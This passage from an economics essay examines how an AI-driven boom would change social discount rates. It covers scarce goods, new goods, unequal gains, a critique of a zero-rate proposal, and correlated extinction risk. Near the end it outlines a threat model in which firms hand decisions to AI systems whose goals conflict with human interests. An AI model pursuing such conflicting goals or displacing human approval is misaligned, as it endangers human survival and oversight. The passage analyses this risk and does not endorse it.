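A boom of this kind wouldn't make everything more plentiful. Robots could build a million houses, but they couldn't make another natural beach. Trammell also lists historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch as things that might stay scarce. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds land, energy and people's attention.

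Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out what uneven growth does to the discount rate. They divided consumption into ordinary goods, C, and environmental quality, E. If C grows faster than E, the price of E relative to C rises each year by

(growth of C − growth of E) / σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can replace one with the other. To value a future loss of E, an analyst discounts at the ordinary rate and subtracts this price rise.

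In the main example, ordinary goods grow at 2.5% a year, the environment stays the same, η is 1.5 and δ is 1%. The Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 4.75%. With a σ of 0.5, the relative price of the environment rises by 5% a year, and the combined rate for environmental losses averages 0.12% over a century. With a σ of 1, the combined rate averages 2.13%.

Faster growth has two effects on the value of the scarce good. It makes people richer, so an extra unit of anything does less good, but it also raises the scarce good's value relative to everything else. Hoel and Sterner show that the second effect is larger if η × σ is below 1. With an η of 1.5, that means a σ below two-thirds.

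Their formula gives opposite results for the AI boom on either side of that line. The table assumes that the scarce good initially makes up a tenth of the total value of consumption and that its supply never changes.

| Ease of replacement | Worth of an extra unit of ordinary goods after the boom | Worth of an extra unit of the scarce good after the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | one-nineteenth of its no-boom level | 1.9 times its no-boom level |
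| Easier to replace (σ = 1) | one-fourteenth of its no-boom level | less than half its no-boom level |

When the good is hard to replace, its share of total value rises from 10% to about 45% during the boom. Growth therefore lowers the discount rate for losses of that good, while raising it steeply for losses of ordinary goods. An AI disaster that burned down warehouses would matter much less to a richer society, but one that destroyed the last rainforests might matter more.

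Nobody knows the value of σ for an economy transformed by AI. Hoel and Sterner regard values between 0.5 and 1 as a reasonable degree of substitutability, and the dividing line falls inside that range. *An Even Sterner Review* uses the same reasoning to argue that rising prices for scarce goods can support Stern's conclusions about climate change without a low discount rate. People who reject a δ of zero could use this argument to support strong action against AI disasters that destroy irreplaceable things.

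### When growth brings new things to buy

In the two-good model, the goods stay the same throughout, but much of economic progress consists of new or better ones. A better television at the same price makes a pound worth more to its buyer. Nicholas Decker makes this point on Marginal Revolution when he objects that growth isn't one thing.

Trammell shows that measured growth can be a poor guide to how much better off people become. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of concerts grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But as they get full and spend a larger share of their income on concerts, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

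Putting that 1% into the Ramsey rule would give a misleading answer for both goods. If η is 1.5 for each good, an extra meal eventually loses about 7.5% of its worth each year, and an extra concert about 1.5%. Economists therefore can't determine the growth term for an AI boom from output forecasts alone. They also need to know what people will be buying.

New goods could hold the rate down, but how far is uncertain. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption without reversing it, and expects the same of AI. That seems a sensible starting point. The commenter says longer lives could be an exception, depending on how much the extra years cost.

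### When a few owners take the gains

Average income can also be a poor guide to how much an extra pound is worth. Suppose everyone starts equal, but a tenth of the population owns the AI and receives all the additional income from the boom. The other nine-tenths continue to get 2% richer each year. After ten years the owners consume about 63 times as much as anyone does today, while everyone else consumes 1.2 times as much.

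If a disaster takes an equal amount from everyone, nine-tenths of the loss falls on people who gained nothing from the boom. A small fixed loss then counts for only 10% less than it would have without the boom. An official who used average national growth would instead cut its value to one-fifteenth, which is too low by a factor of about thirteen.

The error is in the opposite direction if only the owners lose. Destroying one of their data centres would have little direct effect on anyone's welfare, although it might disrupt services that other people use. The growth term should reflect consumption growth among the people who would bear the loss, so one AI disaster may need several discount rates.

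Maresca's later model shows a similar effect on market rates. According to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, faster growth slightly lowers yields at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Both results would change if a government redistributed the gains, because the growth term would rise for everyone.

The gains may also spread without much redistribution. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that owners of capital capture most of the benefit from fundamental inventions, and asks whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. But printing was easy to copy, and it is unclear whether rivals could copy the most capable AI systems as easily.

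### The claim that AI drives the rate to zero

Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, claims that AI abundance will push the social discount rate to zero. He recommends that governments use a zero rate for projects whose benefits come after 2050 and that reduce climate damage, job losses or irreversible ecological harm. The paper has not been through full peer review. It contains two separate arguments.

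In the first, Ayoki sets δ to zero, arguing that any positive value would wipe out the present value of future gains. That isn't true, since a benefit of £1 a year for ever is worth £100 today at a discount rate of 1%. There are respectable ethical arguments for setting δ to zero, but AI-driven abundance isn't a reason to do so.

This leaves a rate of ηg. Ayoki then says that the rate falls to zero because η is above 1 and growth is bounded, but bounded growth can still be positive. For example, permanent growth of 2% a year with an η of 1.5 gives a rate of 3%. The rate would reach zero only if growth stopped, and it would be odd to expect abundance to stop growth.

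The second argument adds a new term to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg − Ω

Here Ω is the value of using AI to complete very long-term public projects sooner. Using estimates from earlier in the paper, Ayoki finds that Ω grows until it equals δ + ηg in 2040, which makes the discount rate about zero.

The ordinary derivation of the Ramsey rule has no term like Ayoki's Ω. If AI lets engineers finish an asteroid defence ten years earlier, the extra protection is a benefit of that project, and an analyst should include it in the project's forecast. Subtracting it from the discount rate would also raise the value of projects that AI doesn't speed up. The units don't match either, because Ayoki's formula gives Ω as an amount of value per year, while the other terms are percentages.

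In the theory, Ω can keep growing after the rate reaches zero. In Ayoki's robustness checks, the rate for 2040 is 1.1% if AI spreads slowly and −0.95% if δ is lower. Zero is therefore one of several possible results, not a general consequence of AI. In the boom scenario, Ω would have to exceed 30% a year to cancel the growth term.

Ayoki also suggests that AI could reduce existential risk to almost nothing. This would lower h and, with it, the rate a little. But he says it would also remove the precautionary term. Because that term is subtracted from the rate, removing it would raise the rate.

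The discount rate can be close to zero for losses of goods that AI can't make more of, as in Hoel and Sterner's example, and for lives if δ and h are both small. Neither result supports using a zero rate for everything a government might buy.

### When more consumption adds almost nothing

The boom would bring people close to the upper limit on welfare that applies when η is above 1. With an η of 1.5 and Jones's value of life, a year's welfare rises from 6 today to 7.3 at the end of the boom, and can never exceed 8. A tenfold increase in consumption after the boom would add only 0.5.

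As Jones pointed out, longer life doesn't run into this limit. Today, for a woman with 40 years to live, doubling her consumption for the rest of her life would do about as much good as four extra years at her present standard of living. At the end of the boom, another doubling would be worth only a little more than one extra year.

For a society in this position, the consumption discount rate matters less and less, because small gains and losses of income hardly affect anyone. Its major decisions are about whether and how long people survive, and the discount rate for those is δ + h. This makes extinction look worse compared with any economic loss, but it also strengthens the case for AI that would cure fatal diseases.

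New goods complicate the argument. In Trammell's examples, any one good can add only a limited amount to welfare, but each invention adds a new one, so total welfare has no fixed ceiling as long as inventions continue. A rich society would be close to satiation only in the goods it already had, and permanently losing the ability to invent would be a serious harm even if everyone stayed alive and comfortable.

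### When growth and danger arrive together

The same technology may bring both the boom and the risk of extinction, which the scenario has treated as separate. Jones argues that they are correlated, because AI capable of raising living standards enormously is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival.

The pressure on firms to hand decisions to AI, which Growiec and Prettner describe, could link faster growth to catastrophic risk. People make decisions far more slowly than machines, so waiting for human approval limits how fast an economy can grow. If the AI systems that take over have goals that conflict with human interests, handing them decisions would create the danger as well as speed up growth. This link is plausible but unproven, and it would be weaker if most of the growth came from narrow systems that people could easily switch off.

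With such a correlation, extinction risk reduces the value of later consumption by less than it reduces the expected number of survivors. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a boom and a 10% chance of extinction during the decade. If extinction is equally likely with and without the boom, it reduces the expected value of an extra unit of later consumption by 10%. If extinction can happen only in the boom, it reduces that value by only about 1%, because the extra unit would do almost no good in a boom. The expected number of survivors falls by 10% in both cases.

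An investor might therefore barely react to an extinction risk that accompanied a boom, and a government that estimated h from bond prices would miss nearly all of that risk. The lives lost would still count in full, and the people who died would have had a great deal to look forward to.

The boom would also lower the extinction risk people should tolerate for a given rate of growth. Under the rule from Jones's first model, 20% growth would justify a yearly risk of up to 3.3% at the start of the boom, when a year of life is worth six years of consumption. By the end, when a year of life is worth about twenty years of consumption, the same growth would justify a risk of up to 1%.

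If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the actual risk could rise while the acceptable risk falls. Society should then slow down before the boom ends, even though δ has not changed and the consumption discount rate is still above 30%. A planner who looked only at that rate would conclude that the future hardly matters, just when the decision about whether humanity has a future is most urgent.
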